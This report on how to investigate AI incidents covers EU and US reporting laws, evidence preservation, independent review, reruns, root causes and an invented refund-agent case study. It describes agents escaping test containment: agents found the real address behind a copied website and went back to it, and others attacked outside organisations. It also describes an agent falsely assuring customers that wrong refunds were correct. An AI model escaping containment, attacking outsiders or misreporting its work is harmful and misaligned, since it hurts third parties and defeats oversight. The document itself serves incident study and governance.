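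The proposals differ from current law on how serious an event must be before it has to be reported. GovAI wants mandatory reports to cover near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Lower thresholds mean more reports, many of them about trivial events. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, address this problem reasonably by asking for very little in most reports and reserving the demanding requirements for a narrow group of serious cases. They also point out that a company often can't tell whether an event revealed a grave risk until someone has investigated it.

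A refund agent that pays the wrong amount may still have acted within its authority, in which case the agencies' definition would not cover the error. An operator needs a separate threshold for complaints, based on the size of the loss, how many people may have suffered the same loss and whether the error could happen again. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that open models and everyday agents urgently need independent incident reporting too. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many of them for finance and business operations.

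### What the law requires

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. A provider must report once it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

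The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, a company that wanted to retrain a faulty hiring model to see whether the error went away would have to tell the authority first. The article doesn't list the logs or model versions to keep, and it leaves the investigation to the provider, although the authority can take measures of its own. Like Article 86, Article 73 lies outside the postponed parts of the Act, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on either before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

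Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to track, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that this duty is flawed because the Act defines serious incidents only for AI systems in use, and because "property" in that definition seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition wouldn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, which damaged nothing physical.

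The Commission's guidelines and its voluntary code of practice extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts. It is also uncertain how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU. It didn't report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

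In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". The laws share one definition, which has four categories. Three of them require actual harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold.

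SB 53 requires developers to disclose little, even about a reportable incident. They only have to summarise it briefly and state when it happened, why it was reportable and whether the model was in internal use. LawAI notes that the law doesn't let the state's Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The reporting duty also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and more efficient training could soon put very capable models below that threshold.

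| Law | What it leaves out about evidence | What it leaves out about outside investigators |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Which data to preserve | No duty to bring in anyone besides the authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Which data to preserve | No required independent investigation |
| California, SB 53 | Any duty to preserve evidence of an incident | No power to order a technical investigation |
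| New York, RAISE Act | What evidence developers must keep | What investigation follows a report |
| Illinois, SB 315 | What evidence developers must keep | An annual independent audit, but no investigation after an incident |

An annual audit may take place many months after an incident, and checking whether a company follows its safety rules is a different task from working out why an agent attacked someone.

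LawAI recommends that California let the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine systems with outside experts and publish the findings. A federal bill could prevent such reforms from taking effect. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported in July 2026 that the bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents but block state laws on the same subject.

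None of these reporting duties would normally apply to a wrong refund. The retailer would have to review it under its own procedures, or because a consumer authority or court required it to.

### Saving the evidence while stopping the harm

After an incident, operators urgently need to stop the harm and preserve evidence, but the quickest way to stop the harm can destroy evidence. Restarting a server may erase its temporary files, and correcting a prompt may overwrite the faulty version. If a short delay is safe, operators should suspend automatic deletion and copy the logs, settings and environment before they change anything else. If an agent is attacking someone, they should cut its connection first, then copy what remains.

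The federal practices include collecting and retaining evidence, and Hoefer reports that they call for tamper-resistant logs. However, they are voluntary, and LaRoche criticises state law for having no such rule. GovAI wants the law to specify which data frontier developers must preserve, while LawAI wants developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years. A good rule would specify both the data and the retention period, because a company could otherwise keep the wrong files or delete the right ones too soon.

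Much of the work of a review has to be done before any incident. Scanlon (2026), in *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems*, calls this forensic readiness, which means setting up a system so that investigators can later examine it. For a deployed product, most of this preparation consists of keeping the run record described earlier. The operator should also be able to preserve records selectively, to protect other customers' privacy.

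A model that has done harm is a harder case. If the developer deletes it, nobody can steal it or run it again, but nobody can test why it acted as it did either. Encrypted weights in storage can't act, so the risks are theft and careless use. To reduce them, the developer can require two people to unlock the model, run it only on isolated machines and set a date for deciding whether to delete it. The agencies likewise advise paying particular attention to ways someone could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. OpenAI encrypted its internal model after the Hugging Face attack, which kept later tests possible, but at the time investigators who needed the model couldn't use it.

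### Who investigates, and on whose terms

GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. The federal practices advise developers to partner with outside auditors and evaluators in advance, which saves time but lets the developer choose the investigator. LawAI's proposal would allow a state agency to intervene without the developer's agreement. This offers more independence, provided the agency can hire people who understand the systems.

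How investigators are paid also matters. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies, took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models. Free audits can't cover a whole industry, and AVERI's Miles Brundage has suggested pooled funding, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". The ban on selecting is the more important part of that rule, because an investigator whose next job depends on the company has a reason to be lenient, even if someone else paid for the current review.

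Public bodies need outside review too. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the incident as one of several across the sector. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, but had not yet settled the scope.

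The mandate should list the questions and the dates to be covered, and let the reviewers extend both if the evidence requires it. The investigators at OpenAI had no such power, so they couldn't examine the earlier message boards.

### Access without giving everything away

Companies object that reviewers could leak trade secrets and customers' data. These risks are real, and they justify controlling access but not refusing it. AVERI's audit used a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where auditors can examine material without taking it away. If the company and the reviewers disagree about a document, a judge, regulator or third person both sides accept can look at it and decide.

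Redwood Research argues for bringing in independent researchers early, even while the company's own understanding is still changing. Early reviewers can ask for data before anyone deletes it, but they may have to work with incomplete files, so they should test how much is missing. At OpenAI, such a test led the company to supply a far more complete set of transcripts, which METR says greatly strengthened the report.

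### Reconstructing and rerunning the event

Reviewers should first build a timeline from the records, using outside sources such as bank statements or another company's server logs wherever they can. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the public reports on Hugging Face had left open in July, and most of them suit any incident involving an agent:

- What instructions and incentives did the agent have?
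- How hard was it to get past the safeguards?
- How did the company detect the problem, and how long did that take?
- How long did it take to stop the harm, and is any of it still going on?
- Had anything similar happened before?
- How soon did the company tell those affected?

When many agents are at work, the reviewers also have to find out which one acted. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to attribute actions to agents, because otherwise a victim may know that an AI attacked them but not whose AI it was.

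Reviewers next decide whether to run the system again. METR's framework includes this step, but GovAI's seven recommendations and the agencies' ten practices do not list it separately. Reviewers can skip the rerun if the records already answer the question.

A rerun can cause new harm. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents run by the testing company Trajectory Labs probed the site and impersonated Epoch's staff, but accessed no private data. According to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site. The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and went back to it twice. A rerun that uses a copied website must therefore also run on a machine with no route to the live one.

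Once reviewers can reproduce the behaviour in a safe setting, they can change one condition at a time. Trajectory had given its agents an impossible task and told them never to stop or give up. To find out which mattered, a reviewer would test an impossible task and a possible one, each with and without the instruction to persist. If the agents attacked the site only when the task was impossible and they had been told to persist, removing either condition would have prevented the attack. A reviewer who tested only one condition might overlook the other.

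### Deciding what caused it

Similar events can have different causes. The incidents at four laboratories in summer 2026 involved separate failures of containment, configuration, authorisation and test design, and Robinson (2026), in *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, warns against treating them as four instances of the same escape. A stronger barrier around the agents would not correct a test that is impossible to complete.

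One event can also have several causes. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how agents in a simulated hacking exercise came to target a real organisation. Engineers had invented a company name that happened to match a real internet domain, their check for such overlaps missed it, and the exercise had internet access. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they tried to get into the real domain, although nobody had told them to go outside the simulation. A different name, no internet access or a more cautious model would each have prevented this.

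Reviewers should list every such condition, along with how confident they are in it and who could have changed it. If they name only the model, the engineers might not fix their name check. If they name only the engineers, people might not ask why some runs of the model went outside while most didn't.

### Learning separately from blame

International aviation rules, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, make preventing accidents the sole purpose of an accident investigation. Courts and regulators decide blame and liability in separate proceedings. In the United States, nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although courts can still consider the underlying facts. Manufacturers and airlines take part in the investigation because they know the aircraft, but the Board directs it and determines the probable cause.

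Pilots and others can report near-misses confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it promptly and it didn't involve an accident or a crime.

AI investigations usually combine these roles. Hoefer notes that a candid report, which reveals what failed and what engineers knew at the time, would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep it vague. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours that protect companies that report early and candidly. LawAI suggests a milder version in which the AI Office would treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and monitor them instead of imposing penalties. A report already doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing under the EU's code of practice.

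If protection for candour covered logs, a company could keep damaging evidence from a victim by including it in a safety report. The aviation model avoids much of this problem by protecting investigators' conclusions more than the facts. An AI rule could do the same, and deny protection to deliberate concealment. An injured person could then still use the original records to claim compensation.

AI also lacks some of what makes the aviation system work. A plane crash is hard to hide, and a standing public body with legal powers investigates it. After many AI incidents, companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Offering companies immunity before anyone can compel an investigation would give them the benefit of the aviation model without its main obligation.

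### Repairing the fault and checking the repair

A remedy should help the people affected as well as fix the system. AISI worked with GitHub, the software platform its agents had used, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had interacted with. It also paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. On 1 October, it reported that it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing.

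The federal practices advise operators to verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents. GovAI goes further and would require developers to plan their fixes, with follow-up to confirm that they have made them and lessons for the rest of the industry. Follow-up by someone else is worth the extra effort because even an open progress report like AISI's is an organisation's assessment of its own work. The reviewer should repeat the test that exposed the fault and check again some weeks later.

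### The complainant's reply and publication

People harmed by an AI system often know things its operator doesn't. The federal practices include coordination with affected parties, but Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that they leave victims dangerously exposed. Complainants should see the draft findings about their case and have time to correct them. Similarly, in aviation, states involved in an investigation, including those where the aircraft was designed and built, normally get 60 days to comment on a draft report. The investigators then either amend the report or, if the commenting state wishes, attach its comments.

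Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs published separate accounts on the same day. Trajectory included its own failures, such as a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch called for informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Its proposal differs from the others in calling for consent, which would give website owners a say before agents arrive.

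No law required either account. Neely argues that both organisations were candid because each knew the other would publish, but concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. A customer can't create the same pressure, because only the company has the logs. A right to reply partly makes up for this, especially if the company has to publish any objections it doesn't accept.

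Reviewers should control publication, but some details need to wait. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce gives developers advance notice of serious flaws when this is likely to reduce harm, but remains free to publish. Companies can also publish on their own initiative. OpenAI released six reports of concerning model behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, but under a voluntary framework the company decides what to publish.

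The mandate should limit redactions to specific grounds, such as personal data, trade secrets and unfixed security flaws. The report should mark each redaction and state whether any conclusion depends on the hidden material. Regulators can still receive the full version. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing such reports between states through a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

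### An invented example: refunds on voucher orders

In this fictional case, an online retailer uses an AI agent to calculate and pay refunds. A customer bought a €120 jacket with a €20 voucher, so she paid €100. When she returned it on 3 June, the agent refunded €80. She complained on 17 June.

**Trigger.** A complaints officer compares the payment record with the refund and sees that the customer is owed €20. The officer repays it, then searches the retailer's database for other refunds that don't match the amount paid. Of 1,200 refunds on voucher orders in the past four weeks, 252 were too low, by an average of €18. The retailer's policy calls for a full review if an error affects more than 50 customers.

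**Preservation.** The same day, the retailer pauses deletion of voucher order records and saves the agent's instructions, settings and model version. In the meantime, staff approve these refunds by hand so the agent can't underpay anyone else.

The head of complaints leads the review, because the engineers who run the agent would be judging their own work if they led it. An outside consultant joins for two days. They have to find out what went wrong, when it began, whom it affected and whether it could happen again.

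**Access.** The consultant works on the retailer's computers, sees the records with customers' names removed, and chooses which ones to examine. The payment company's statements confirm that the retailer's list of refunds is complete.

**Reconstruction.** The wrong refunds began on 20 May, when database engineers changed the "total" field from the price before the voucher to the price after it. The agent was still instructed to subtract the voucher from the total. In most runs it identified from another line that the customer had paid €100, but in 21% it subtracted the voucher a second time.

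**Reproduction.** The reviewers run the agent 100 times on the recorded input from the customer's case, in a test system with no connection to payments. The agent calculates €80 in 22 runs, close to the rate among real customers. The model's provider doesn't offer bitwise repeatability, but the reviewers don't need it because the payment records already prove the underpayment.

**One changed condition.** They restore the field's old value, €120, and change nothing else. The agent makes no errors in 300 runs, so its error rate with the old value is probably below 1%. At 10 cents a run, the two tests cost €40.

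**Cause.** The database change and the outdated instruction together caused the error. The error lasted four weeks because nobody told the agent's engineers about the change and no automatic check compared refunds with payments.

**Remedy.** The retailer pays the other customers without waiting for them to complain, which brings the total to about €4,500. Ordinary software now calculates the amounts, and the agent only explains them.

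The customer reads the draft and replies that it leaves out an exchange on 4 June, when she asked the agent whether €80 was right and it assured her that it was. The reviewers had missed this because they looked only at runs that paid refunds. They search the other conversations and find 31 customers who had received the same false assurance. The retailer now sends every dispute about an amount to a person.

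The retailer publishes a two-page summary that names no one and includes the customer's correction. A month later, the consultant repeats the database search on the next 1,100 voucher refunds and finds no errors.

### How much effort a case deserves

If the officer's database search had found no other underpayments, the retailer could reasonably have stopped after repaying the €20. An hour's search was worth more than a thousand reruns at that point, because it showed that the error was not confined to one customer. The agencies also expect some of their practices to depend on an incident's severity, but they leave a scoring system for future work. Until there is an accepted one, an operator could use a simple scale:

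| Harm | Reviewer | Extent of the review |
|---|---|---|
| One small loss that the operator can repay | Complaints staff | Read the record, search for similar cases, correct the mistake |
| A loss shared by many people, or one important decision, such as a refused loan | Someone outside the team that runs the system, with an outside expert if needed | All the stages, with reruns if the records leave doubt |
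| Death, serious injury, an attack on outsiders or an agent beyond its operator's control | Investigators the operator didn't choose | All the stages, with complete transcripts, use of the model, a search for causes in training and a public report |

Few incidents belong in the last row, and repeating one could cost far more than investigating it, so cost is a weak objection to what that row requires. Cost is a much better reason not to require the same of every small business. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for many events, and only a brief notice at first where a full report would interfere with stopping the harm.

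The scale should count the harm that could easily have followed as well as the harm that did. If the refund agent had issued one customer a €50,000 refund and the bank had happened to block it, nobody would have lost any money, but the retailer would still have needed to know why the agent could issue such a large refund.
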